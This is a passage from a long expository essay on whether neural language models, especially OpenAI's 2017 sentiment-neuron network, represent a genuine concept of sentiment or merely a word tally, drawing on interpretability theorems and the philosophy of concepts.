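The running total in the example is a word tally, twice the number of "great"s minus twice the number of "terrible"s, and it is also the best possible inference about the writer's attitude. When words are independent given the sentiment, inferring the latent variable is the same as tallying words, so no experiment on such texts could show that a network does one and not the other.

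The independence assumption is false for English, but the classifiers that ignore word order get 88% on IMDB, so it can't be a disastrous approximation for ordinary reviews. It fails for phrases like "not great". To handle them, each word's contribution has to depend on the words before it:

$$\log_2\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{fav},\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}{P(w_i\mid\text{unf},\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}$$

Suppose that after "not", the word "great" has a probability of 0.1 in favourable reviews and 0.4 in unfavourable ones. It then contributes log₂(0.1/0.4) = −2 instead of +2. The contributions still add up to the log-odds, so one number can still store the result, but calculating each contribution takes more work. A tally adds the same amount for "great" wherever it occurs, while a network that tracks the writer's attitude has to take the context into account.

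So finding sentiment in a single unit or direction is no evidence that the network has more than a tally, since a tally and a richer representation both need only one number. Only texts that break the independence assumption can distinguish the two.

Li and colleagues raise a similar worry about other features. Simple linear summaries of how often words occur together already contain rough versions of features such as gender and the relation between a country and its capital. A network that contains one of these features may therefore have done little to produce it.

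### Theories of why prediction helps with classification

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, tried to prove that good prediction leads to good classification. They start from the idea that sentiment analysis is a form of sentence completion. After a favourable film review, ":)" is more likely than ":(". If you add "This movie is" to the end of the review, you can compare the probabilities of "good" and "boring" instead. They call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it well. For such tasks they prove that

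$$\text{classification loss} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the loss that remains even with the true probabilities, $B$ limits the size of the weights, $\epsilon$ is how far the model's prediction loss is above the minimum, and $\gamma$ is roughly the share of the model's training text that resembles the texts to classify.

The bound supports the general idea, because better prediction (a smaller $\epsilon$) lowers the maximum possible classification loss, but it is often too loose to be useful in practice. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, the second term is about 0.14 if the training text consists entirely of reviews. If reviews make up only 1% of the text, the term is about 1.41, which is worse than the hinge loss of 1 that a classifier gets by outputting zero for every text. Saunshi and colleagues note that this is the worst case, in which all the model's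 errors fall on the reviews, and they prove a tighter bound for errors that are more evenly spread. Even so, the formula shows why training on Amazon reviews helped so much.

They also tested the completion idea on a small version of GPT-2, by training classifiers on different outputs of the model:

| Input to the classifier | SST accuracy | SST accuracy with a prompt added |
|---|---|---|
| The final 768-number activation | 87.5% | 89.4% |
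| Probabilities of about 30 relevant next words | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Probabilities of one or two next words per class | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| 768 random mixtures of all next-word probabilities | 67.5% | 76.4% |

A short list of well-chosen words accounts for most of the classifier's performance. The list resembles the ones that Pang and colleagues' students drew up, but the classifier uses words the model predicts will come next, which need not appear in the review.

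The full activation still does better than the word probabilities, and Saunshi and colleagues say that their analysis does not fully explain why. Their first theorem applies to any language model whose predictions are good enough, even a table of how often short word sequences occur. It therefore gives a reason to expect that sentiment can be decoded from a model's predictions, but it does not show how the model arrives at them.

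### Theories of why the result is a direction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) examines why features such as sentiment so often lie along a direction. It assumes that a few hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as positive versus negative sentiment, generate text. In this model, the context determines some of the concepts and leaves others open, and the next token reveals the values of all of them.

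A language model's last step multiplies the final activation $f(x)$ for a context $x$ by a vector $g(y)$ for each possible token $y$, and converts the results to probabilities. For any two tokens,

$$\ln\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1)-g(y_0)\big)$$

Some pairs of words differ only in sentiment, such as "superb" and "awful", or "delicious" and "disgusting". If the odds of the favourable word over its partner are the same for both pairs in every context that leaves the sentiment open, then $f(x)$ has the same product with both differences in all of these contexts. The two differences must then be equal within the space that the contexts span, so they point in the same direction there. The condition on the odds holds if the concepts are independent, which is a strong assumption about real language.

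Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument that doesn't rely on it. When a context rules a word out, its true probability is zero, and the model can approach zero only by making the product in the formula ever larger. There are many ways to do this, but in a simplified version of the problem, gradient descent, the standard training method, always makes the differences between such pairs parallel in the end. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In Meta's LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned best with related word pairs, though far less closely than in the simulations. Neither the simulations nor the LLaMA-2 tests involved reviews.

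For sentiment, the most doubtful assumption is that each token reveals every concept. "Terrible" reveals a good deal about the writer's attitude, but "the" reveals nothing. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop this requirement and reach a more informative result. Under their conditions, the final activation is approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c\mid x)] + b$$

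where the brackets hold the log-probability of each possible setting $c$ of the hidden variables, and $A$ and $b$ are constants. If sentiment were the only hidden variable and had two values, this would reduce to one fixed direction times the log-odds, plus a constant, so the activation would contain the running total from the "great" and "terrible" example. But the approximation is guaranteed only as the context and the next token come close to determining the hidden variables. A plainly enthusiastic review might meet that condition, whereas a sarcastic or mixed one does not.

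Both theorems also concern the activation just before the output, but Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, for sentiment as well as for other features, and that nobody has explained why. They also list features that don't lie along a direction, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The theorems therefore help explain why directions appear, but we can't use them to predict that sentiment will have one in a particular layer of a particular model.

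Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, question whether the alignment should be perfect even in theory. They consider two properties, shape and colour, and ask whether the direction from circle to square is the same for red objects as for blue ones. The same question arises for sentiment, where the direction from unfavourable to favourable might differ between film reviews and kettle reviews. In their simplest model, the cosine between the two directions at the end of training is

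$$\alpha = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

$\nu_x$ measures how strongly the inputs mix the two properties, relative to how clearly they show the property of interest. $\nu_y$ measures the same for the outputs the network has to produce. If both are 0.25, the cosine is only 0.6. It reaches 1 only if $\nu_x$ or $\nu_y$ is zero.

This model is a small linear network trained to match target outputs, so it is very different from a language model. But alignment also levelled off well below perfect in an image network that Yang and colleagues trained. They also show that a lower cosine makes a probe trained in one setting less accurate in the other. We should probably expect a sentiment direction to carry over partly from one kind of text to another, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

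### Networks that do learn from sentiment labels

Networks trained on sentiment labels also store the evidence as one number, as expected if one number is enough. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) found that the fixed points of such networks, which are states that a network stays in once it reaches them, form an approximate line. Words push the state along this line in one direction or the other. Each point on the line is stable, so the state stays where the last word left it, and its position serves as a running total of the evidence.

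The number of dimensions also fits the log-odds account. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort texts into N categories generally represent the evidence in a shape with N − 1 dimensions. This matches the number of log-odds needed to compare each of the other categories with the first. For two categories, one log-odds value is enough, and the shape is a line.

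To handle context, a network needs more than a running total of sentiment. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) trained a network on an artificial language in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. As before, the network had a line of nearly stable states for the running total, but it also had separate patterns of activity that appeared after "extremely" or "not" and then died away. The network therefore partly separated storing the total from working out what each word adds to it.

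These networks were trained with labels, and only to classify sentiment, so it makes sense that they kept little other information. Networks can therefore form a compact store for sentiment with or without labels. It is more surprising that the 2017 network formed one, because it also had to track spelling, grammar and the product under review.

### Can anything learn a new concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a basic concept. If he is right, no network can discover one. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes how the argument developed. Fodor assumed that learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it covers and testing them against examples. Suppose someone has to work out what distinguishes one pile of reviews from another. The right hypothesis is "these are the favourable ones", but only someone who can already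 think of a review as favourable can form it. A learner can build a compound concept such as "small or red" from simpler ones, but a basic concept isn't made of simpler ones, so the learner must have had it all along.

In 1975 Fodor concluded that learning can't increase what a mind can express. By 1981 he had concluded that nearly every concept with its own word, including "carburetor", is basic and therefore innate, although experience might be needed to trigger it. In 2008 he extended the argument to compound concepts, reasoning that testing whether something is green or triangular already requires thinking of it as green or triangular.

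Rule and Piantadosi note that the puzzle applies to neural networks too. A network's design determines which weight settings are possible before training begins, and training only selects one of them. In this sense, the sentiment unit was available to OpenAI's network before it was trained on any reviews.

They reply that human minds can in principle carry out any computation, so learning can't consist in gaining the power to express more. In practice, though, memory is limited, and learning helps with that. A mind that can combine only five symbols at once can't express an idea with six parts unless it first names two groups of three. They also argue that concepts can consist of parts that are not concepts, much as a letter in a computer file consists of bits. This fits the 2017 network well, because it built its unit from weights and gates that mean nothing by themselves and so didn't need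 an earlier concept of favourableness.

Finally, they treat possession of a concept as a matter of degree:

$$\text{degree of possession} = T(c) - R(c)$$

$T(c)$ is the total information needed to specify the concept $c$, and $R(c)$ is the part the learner still has to get from outside. Their illustration is a word processor with 19 unlabelled buttons, each of which types one chapter of *The Hobbit*. The whole text takes about 587,000 bits to specify, but the user has to supply only the order of the chapters, which is about 57 bits. With an ordinary word processor, the user would have to supply nearly all 587,000 bits.

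The 13 bits needed to pick out the sentiment unit are only roughly comparable to those 57, because the researcher needs them, not the network. Before training, someone who wanted a sentiment unit would also have had to supply the weights.

A follower of Fodor could object that this changes what "possess" means, and Rule and Piantadosi admit that they are replacing Fodor's notion of possession more than refuting a premise. But if being able to reach a concept counts as having it, as it does under Fodor's notion, an untrained network has every concept that any setting of its weights could represent. The psychologist Susan Carey, whom they quote, calls possession in this sense "unproblematic, but empty".

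Fodor's argument therefore gives no good reason to deny that the 2017 network learned something new. But we can't tell from the reply what the network learned, because an untrained network also lacks a weighted tally of words and has to build one from parts.

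## What it takes to have a concept

Anyone who claims that a network has a concept of sentiment, and not just a tally of words, needs an account of what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, word-like items that combine into thoughts. Other theorists take concepts to be abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them. Followers of the logician Gottlob Frege take concepts to be abstract objects, which exist whether or not anyone grasps them.

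The standard also varies between fields. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, animal researchers often ask only whether an animal's responses generalise across a category, while psychologists and philosophers more often require some processing beyond perception. OpenAI's 2017 network easily met the animal researchers' standard, because the unit it learned from Amazon reviews also sorted film and restaurant reviews by sentiment. Philosophers have proposed stricter conditions, each of which would require something different of a network.

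### Sorting cases

On one view, you have a concept only if you can sort the things it applies to from the things it doesn't. Fodor (2004), in *Having Concepts*, rejects this condition, which he describes as part of the orthodoxy of twentieth-century philosophy. Nobody can sort every dog from every non-dog, since some dogs died long ago and left no trace, so even the condition's defenders can only require you to sort good instances in favourable circumstances.

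For sentiment, good instances are plainly worded reviews. The IMDB set consists largely of these because Maas and colleagues left out reviews with middling scores. The 2017 unit classified 92.30% of the set correctly, so it meets the weakened condition.

The best objection is that sorting doesn't reveal which concept the sorter is using. Suppose all dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone with the concept of a barker but not of a dog will sort dogs from other animals perfectly. To find out which concept they have, we need to know what they would do with a silent dog or a barking seal. To show that it has the concept of sentiment, a network would therefore have to sort texts correctly even when the features that usually accompany a sentiment are missing or appear without it.

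Fodor thinks even this is not enough. Every possible triangle is a closed three-sided figure and vice versa, yet someone could have the concept of one without the concept of the other. Sorting triangles would show that someone has the concept TRIANGLE only if they sorted them *as triangles*, and a definition that says so is circular. Fodor himself holds that having the concept DOG just means being able to think about dogs as such. This avoids the circularity, but it leaves an experimenter very little to test.

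### Drawing the right conclusions

To have a concept, a thinker must also accept some of the inferences it makes available. In Fodor's example, if an old woman swallowed a tree, she swallowed something vegetable. Similarly, if a review is favourable, its writer probably recommends the product and probably won't return it.

It is hard to say which inferences count. If all of them do, hardly any two people share a concept, because almost everyone has some odd belief about almost everything. If only some count, we need a principled way to separate inferences that belong to the concept from those that reflect facts about the world, and Fodor argues that nobody has found one. For example, a customer who praises a kettle but gives it one star because of the courier still understands praise, even though the step from a favourable review to a high star rating looks like part of the concept of sentiment.

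A modest version of the inference condition requires the state that marks a text as favourable to affect several later predictions in the right way, for example by raising the probability of "recommend" and lowering that of "refund". The 2017 steering experiments are weak evidence of such effects. But a word tally could also have these effects if the network used it to make its predictions. Because the inference condition concerns a state's effects and the sorting condition concerns its causes, meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other.

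### Combining the concept with others

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, which holds that someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they can conceive of, and that *b* is F, for other things *b*. For example, if you can think that the review is favourable and that the letter is long, you can also think that the letter is favourable and that the review is long.

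Even human beings may not meet the generality constraint if it is read strictly. Evans conceded that it might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms", and exempted combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is prime". Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that the constraint leaves three things open: what kind of ability it requires, what counts as entertaining a thought, and how many combinations the thinker must manage. The constraint is implausible if all three are settled strictly and trivial if they are settled leniently. *The generality of particular thought* rejects a strong version and defends a weaker one that covers a reasonable range of combinations.

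Even a weak version of this requirement is hard for a sentiment unit to meet. The same internal state would have to represent sentiment about kettles, court rulings and chess openings, and do so inside larger thoughts such as "if the review had been favourable". The 2017 network did worse than older methods on the opinions in MPQA, which suggests that its ability is narrower.

A single number also can't record what the writer likes. If a reviewer loves a laptop's screen and hates its battery, a running total of sentiment could end near zero, as it would for a reviewer with no opinion. To represent the screen as good and the battery as bad, the network needs a way to attach a value to each. One sentiment unit can't do this alone, though it could be part of a system that does.

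Fodor argues against the sorting condition by appealing to how concepts combine. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-flying things at night, so someone who can recognise each kind may still be unable to recognise a night-flying bluebird. Similarly, a classifier that does well on typical favourable texts and typical obituaries might fail on a favourable obituary because words about death skew its prediction.

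### Being able to get it wrong

Many philosophers also hold that you have a concept only if you can misapply it. This requires a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on how you happen to apply the concept. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that a tree ring carries information about a tree's age without involving any cognitive system. If a drought leaves a ring missing, someone who counts the rings gets the age wrong, but the tree has made no mistake.

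The 2017 unit might be like the tree ring. It is wrong about 7.7% of the IMDB reviews if we say that it represents sentiment, but never wrong if we say that it represents whatever property of the text sets its value. *Use and usability* (2026) describes two assumptions that make error possible, one about what the information is useful for and the other about the format in which the rest of the system can use it. For example, if we count only information that a linear decoder can read, even the best linear decoder will make some mistakes, and these can count as misrepresentations.

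A third option is to look at how the state came about. Teleological theories derive standards of correctness from functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. A heart's function is to pump, so a heart that doesn't pump is defective. Similarly, a state whose function is to represent X is in error when it occurs without X. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) endorse an argument by Mollo and Millière that language models' internal states can have such functions, because training selects them for their effects.

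Training selected the sentiment neuron because it improved predictions of the next character. When a complaint ends in "Wonderful", friendly text may well come next, so a high value would be correct by that standard, and the mistake would be to read it as the writer's opinion. A defender could reply that the neuron improved predictions *by* tracking the writer's opinion, which makes tracking it the neuron's function. The training history doesn't settle which function the neuron has, because the writer's opinion and the tone of the upcoming text almost always agreed in the training text.

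Harding (2023) offers a more practical criterion in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which names sentiment as a property a network might represent. A representation is incorrect if it causes later parts of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks. A network would meet this condition with a sarcastic complaint only if its later processing treated the complaint as praise, for example by predicting "highly recommended". A wrong answer from a classifier that researchers attached afterwards would not be enough.

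*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) does not include misrepresentation among the requirements for representation. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways works for a driver who stays on them, while a driver who holds a perfect map upside down can get lost. A representation's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself explain whether its user succeeds or fails. This is a good argument against equating failure with misrepresentation, but it doesn't show that a state could represent sentiment without being able to be wrong about it, since even the highway map is wrong about the side streets.

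### Six properties that usually agree

Two properties are coextensive if exactly the same things have them, which makes it hard to tell which one a response detects. A frog's brain responds when a fly passes, but it could be detecting flies, food or small dark moving things. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes the same problem for probes. If the basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of pictures, a direction that seems to represent basketballs may represent orange.

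A "sentiment" unit has at least six candidates for what it tracks:

- **Attitude:** what the writer thinks of the thing described.
- **Verdict:** what a typical reader takes the text so far to say about it.
- **Word balance:** how far pleasant words outnumber unpleasant ones.
- **Stars:** the rating the writer gives.
- **Praise next:** the chance that favourable words follow.
- **Events:** how good or bad the things described are.

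On a plain rave or a plain complaint, these mostly agree. But each pair disagrees on some text, as these invented examples show:

| Pair | Text | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, verdict | "You will never see another film like it," meant as an insult | Attitude bad, verdict good |
| Attitude, word balance | "Murder, betrayal and despair on every page, and I couldn't put it down." | Attitude good, balance negative |
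| Attitude, stars | "The kettle is superb. One star because the courier left it in the rain." | Attitude good, stars low |
| Attitude, praise next | "I love this phone. My only complaint is …" | Attitude good, praise unlikely |
| Attitude, events | "The best account of the famine I have read." | Attitude good, events bad |
| Verdict, word balance | "Nobody could call this wonderful, superb or great." | Verdict bad, balance positive |
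| Verdict, stars | "Does what it says on the box," with five stars | Verdict lukewarm, stars high |
| Verdict, praise next | "Terrible box, terrible manual, slow delivery, but the radio itself is …" | Verdict so far bad, praise likely |
| Verdict, events | "A dull film about a delightful wedding." | Verdict bad, events good |
| Word balance, stars | "Not one bad or boring minute," with five stars | Balance negative, stars high |
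| Word balance, praise next | "This beautiful lamp looked wonderful in the shop, but at home …" | Balance positive, praise unlikely |
| Word balance, events | "The doctors found no cancer, no infection and no damage." | Balance negative, events good |
| Stars, praise next | "One star, though I admit the best thing about this blender is …" | Stars low, praise likely |
| Stars, events | "The lovers marry, the village is saved, and I had been asleep for an hour," with one star | Stars low, events good |
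| Praise next, events | "Our flight was cancelled and our bags were lost, but the hotel staff were absolutely …" | Praise likely, events bad |

A unit that followed the attitude or the verdict could reasonably be called a sentiment unit, while one that followed the word balance or the events would track valence. High accuracy on IMDB doesn't show which of these a unit follows, because texts like those in the table are rare among ordinary reviews.

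Sometimes no text can separate two properties. In the artificial language where the only telling words were "great" and "terrible", let $p$ be the probability, given the words so far, that the writer's attitude is favourable. The probability that the next such word is "great" is then

$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

When the best estimate of a writer's attitude and the chance of praise determine each other on every possible text, a unit that tracks one also tracks the other. In English the two can vary separately, because a word like "but" can change what comes next without changing what the writer thinks.

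*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) takes the problem further by imagining two communities that live in very different worlds and share no concepts, but whose words have the same statistics. A model trained only on those statistics could not tell which community's concepts the words express. The argument requires the statistics to match exactly across the whole vocabulary, and it ignores that any actual training text came from only one of the communities. If it succeeds, it counts equally against every concept a language model might have, so it doesn't help us decide whether a particular unit is closer to attitude or to word balance.

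### Fodor's requirements as tests for networks

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, designed experiments to address part of this debate. They started from five requirements that Fodor set out in 1998: concepts act as causes in the mind, apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts and thoughts, are often learned, and can be shared by different people. They left out learning, since few people doubt that networks learn, and based four tests on the other requirements.

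Their networks sorted pictures into 18 classes with invented names, one for each combination of three layouts, three shapes and two edge styles. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They used three networks already trained on other images and two trained from scratch on 1,000 examples per class. A linear classifier predicted the class from each network's output, and linear probes predicted the layout, shape and edge style.

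**Grounding** requires the network to apply a label for the right reason. Lovering and Pavlick generated pictures that differed in only one feature, such as shape, and checked whether the label changed accordingly. The networks were right about 98% of the time. When 99% of the training pictures of one class were red, and the other classes were similarly tied to colours, the pretrained networks still labelled about 75% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This shows that they had learned more than colour, though colour clearly caused some errors.

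**Sameness of type** requires a concept to take the same form in different combinations. A probe was trained to recognise layouts among clean-edged ovals, then tested on layouts among other shapes and edges. Accuracy on the new combinations was around 75%, and higher when the training examples were more varied.

**Modularity** requires that removing one concept leaves the others in place. For example, Lovering and Pavlick found the direction that best separated the layouts and removed it from the activation. The layout probe's accuracy then fell to near chance, while the probes for shape and edge style mostly kept working.

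**Causality** requires that removing a concept also changes what the system does. Without shape, the classifier should be unable to tell a dax from the matching class with rectangles. All five networks failed this test because the classifier still recovered the removed property far more often than chance, and removing further directions damaged everything at once.

The networks could pass the modularity test and fail the causality test if they stored the information more than once. Suppose two units are both at 1 for ovals and −1 for rectangles. If the probe reads the first unit and the classifier reads the second, setting the first to zero disables the probe but doesn't affect the classifier. Lovering and Pavlick suggest another possibility, that the networks form a separate concept for each whole class and the classifier uses only those concepts. The evidence they found for this across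 the layers was mixed. On average, a layer that was bad at recognising the parts was also bad at recognising the classes, but in most networks the two kinds of mistake occurred on different pictures until the final layer.

The removal method may also be at fault, as the researchers acknowledge, because it deletes only linear information and they applied it only to the network's output. As in Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion of the sentiment unit, the network had finished computing before the deletion, and the "behaviour" came from a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves. The result shows that a clean, reusable feature need not be the one a classifier relies on, but it leaves open whether networks have causally effective concepts.

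Fodor might not have accepted the tests, because the grounding test is a sorting test and by 2004 he denied that sorting is any part of having a concept. Lovering and Pavlick claim only that passing their tests is necessary for having a concept, and say that their criteria would probably carry over to other theories. Researchers could adapt the tests to sentiment by checking whether a direction found in film reviews also tracks sentiment in kettle reviews, and whether removing it stops the model from predicting praise but leaves its information about the topic intact.

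### Carrying information and using it

Freiesleben counts a part of a model as representing a concept if it meets two conditions. The part must be active when the concept applies (coactivation), and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions (functional role). Li, Viégas and Wattenberg state a related requirement mathematically.

On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about its streets, but someone who uses it to mop up milk isn't exploiting that information. Likewise, removing a sentiment unit might worsen a network's predictions simply by disrupting its calculations,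 even if the network doesn't use the unit's information about sentiment. To show that the network uses the unit *as* a sign of sentiment, researchers would have to show that removing it specifically worsens predictions that depend on sentiment.

Carrying information is the easy part. The mutual information between two variables is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for the next word. Half of the IMDB reviews are favourable, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. If the 2017 unit's errors fall equally on both kinds of review, a cut-off with 92.30% accuracy leaves about 0.39 bits of uncertainty and so supplies about 0.61. But mutual information is symmetrical. The label carries 0.61 bits about the unit too, and nobody would say that the label represents the unit.

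Freiesleben lists the sentiment neuron among the discoveries behind a popular view that networks learn human concepts and store them in single units, but finds only mixed support for the claim that they learn human concepts. Features learned for one task often help with another, so networks must learn more than accidents of their training data. But noise too slight for people to see can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, which suggests that it relies on features people don't use. Reviews have such features too. Pang and colleagues treated question marks and exclamation marks as signs of a bad review, and these help a classifier even though they aren't part of anyone's idea of an unfavourable opinion.

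The evidence for single units is weaker still. In a well-known study of image networks, researchers matched units to concepts by comparing the region of a picture where a unit was most active with the region people had marked as showing the concept. An overlap of 4% counted as a match, and even the best examples reached only 30%. One network had up to 37 units for "airplane". In a follow-up, removing units cut accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average.

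Freiesleben's scepticism is well founded for those image networks, but it applies less directly to the sentiment neuron. The neuron's coactivation with sentiment is much stronger than a 4% overlap. Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion, which Freiesleben cites as evidence that removing meaningful-looking neurons has little effect, left the network itself intact. Freiesleben's doubts also mostly concern networks trained on labelled examples. Freiesleben thinks generative models are more likely to represent concepts, because they have to produce data as well as classify it.

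### Look-up tables and degrees of understanding

On a deflationary view, a language model has no concepts because it only reproduces patterns from its training text. In the extreme version, the model is a huge look-up table that matches inputs to stored outputs. Yetman replies that such a table has no output for an input it doesn't contain. One language model, trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello with a quarter of the game tree left out, still made legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games, compared with 99.99% for a model whose training data had no such gap.

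A defender of the look-up table could say that the model retrieves approximate matches, as a crude translator might handle "kitty" by noticing that it shares letters with "kitten". Yetman answers that grouping inputs by shared features already involves representing those features. This is a fair reply, but a word tally meets the same standard, since it also groups reviews by shared features and works on reviews it has never seen. Refuting the look-up table therefore does not refute the more modest deflationary view that the network represents words and their usual associations but has nothing that counts as a concept of sentiment.

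Beckmann and Queloz argue that understanding comes in tiers. The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a model links many different appearances of a thing to one internal feature, usually a direction. The higher tiers are knowledge of facts about the world and a grasp of the principles that connect them. They ask which mechanism performs a given task instead of whether the model as a whole understands, because a single model can use sophisticated mechanisms alongside crude ones. For example, a model could judge sentiment by tallying words in easy reviews and use a more sophisticated mechanism in hard ones.

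Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept-like feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, which shows *sensitivity*. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which shows *specificity*. When the researchers fixed its value at ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature has a causal role.

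They also note that a sceptic can accept the first two findings, because any good predictor will contain states that correlate with the sources of its data. The steering result partly addresses this objection, but it relied on setting the feature to ten times the maximum, which is far outside normal operation. The strange answer is also a poor example of misapplying a concept, because the researchers caused the error. The case for a sentiment concept would be stronger if a feature responded to praise in many forms, stayed low for merely cheerful text, and changed the model's predictions sensibly at ordinary values.

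Someone with a demanding view could accept all this and still decline to call the feature a concept, arguing that it doesn't combine freely enough or that the model can't think about sentiment as such. It can also be a mistake to look for such a feature, because one needn't exist. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we might sensibly say a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though nothing in its program has that content. A language model might likewise handle praise and blame well without any single state that means "favourable".

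Beckmann and Queloz also point out that a feature's strength can measure either how much of a property is present, as with loudness, or how strong the evidence is that the property is present. Sentiment comes in degrees, but the running total that helps a network predict text measures evidence. Suppose that "fine" is twice as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones, and "magnificent" sixteen times as common. Each "fine" adds 1 to the base-2 log-odds and each "magnificent" adds 4, so a lukewarm review with six "fine"s gets a higher total than a rave with a single "magnificent". A unit that worked this way would measure how certain it is that a review is favourable, rather than how favourable the review is.

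## A formal definition: learned, emergent and causal

Most philosophical conditions for having a concept don't specify what an experimenter should measure. Li and colleagues, who treat the sentiment neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind, wrote theirs as equations that an experiment can check, and they call what the equations define a "world model". According to *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), people have used this phrase for simulators, for programs that predict the next observation, and for the knowledge implicit in a large model. In Li and colleagues' narrower sense, a network has a world model if its activations represent the current state of some part of the world, even if it can't simulate what would happen next.

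### From the world to the activations

The definition starts with the world, $W$. For the sentiment neuron, this includes the people who wrote the Amazon reviews and their feelings about what they had bought. Writing and collecting the reviews turns this world into text, $X$. Li and colleagues treat the process as a function $\alpha$ from $W$ to $X$. The definition doesn't require anyone to write this function down, which nobody could do.

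The network turns the text into an output, $Y$, which consists of probabilities for the next character. We can cut this computation in two at the activations, $Z$, so that $f_1$ goes from the text to the activations and $f_2$ goes from the activations to the output:

$$W \xrightarrow{\ \alpha\ } X \xrightarrow{\ f_1\ } Z \xrightarrow{\ f_2\ } Y$$

Finally, $M$ is the simplified picture of the world that the network may contain, in this case the writer's sentiment. A function $\varphi$ describes the world in terms of $M$, and a function $g$ reads $M$ from the activations. The activations contain the model if both give the same answer for every state of the world $w$:

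$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

For the 2017 network, $g$ takes the 4,096 activations and returns the value of the sentiment unit, and $\varphi$ is a person's label for the sentiment.

$\varphi$ should start from the world, but SST's labellers start from the text because they only read the review. With their labels, $M$ is therefore how readers interpret the words. IMDB's labels do come from the writers, but then the equation can't hold exactly, because writers with different attitudes can produce the same text. If one writer means "You will never see another film like it" as praise and another means it as an insult, the network computes the same activations for both, so $g$ gives the same answer.

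### Why both functions have to be simple

Li and colleagues limit $\varphi$ to functions that people can understand, a class they admit is vague. For sentiment, these are functions that "a human labeler can quickly compute". They set this limit because without it every unit would model something. The value of unit 17 in an untrained network, for example, depends on the review, and the review depends on the writer, so some function leads from the world to that value. With this function as $\varphi$, the equation holds perfectly, but $\varphi$ describes nothing that anyone would recognise.

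An unrestricted $g$ causes a different problem, because it could compute sentiment itself. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, almost surely produce different activations at the last token for different texts, even before training. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. An unrestricted $g$ could therefore recover the exact review from an untrained transformer's activations and run a good sentiment classifier on it. The theorem doesn't cover the 2017 network, which is of an older type, but the same method works on any network whose activations preserve most of the text.

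Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate the problem with encryption. An encrypted document has exactly as much mutual information with its topic as the plain version, because mutual information ignores how hard the decoding is. They use a measure of *usable* information instead. For a representation $R$ and a sentiment label $S$, it is

$$I_V(R \to S) = H_V(S) - H_V(S \mid R)$$

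Here $H_V(S \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about $S$ that remains when the best predictor in an allowed class $V$ is given $R$. The measure equals ordinary mutual information if $V$ contains every function, but the encrypted document is nearly useless if $V$ contains only linear functions. Li and colleagues restrict $g$ similarly, to single coordinates for the sentiment neuron and often to linear functions for other features.

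### Learned

Even a simple $g$ can succeed for an uninteresting reason, namely that the text already contained $M$ in an equally simple form. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no function $h$ in a class of simple functions of the text satisfies

$$h(x) = g(f_1(x)) \quad \text{for every text } x$$

Input data can contain more than it seems to. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens, which says that if a system's state consists of $n$ numbers, then under mild conditions $2n+1$ successive readings of one quantity contain a faithful image of the whole state. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, so five successive angles are enough. A network that reads angles and represents the full state may have added very little to what its input already contained.

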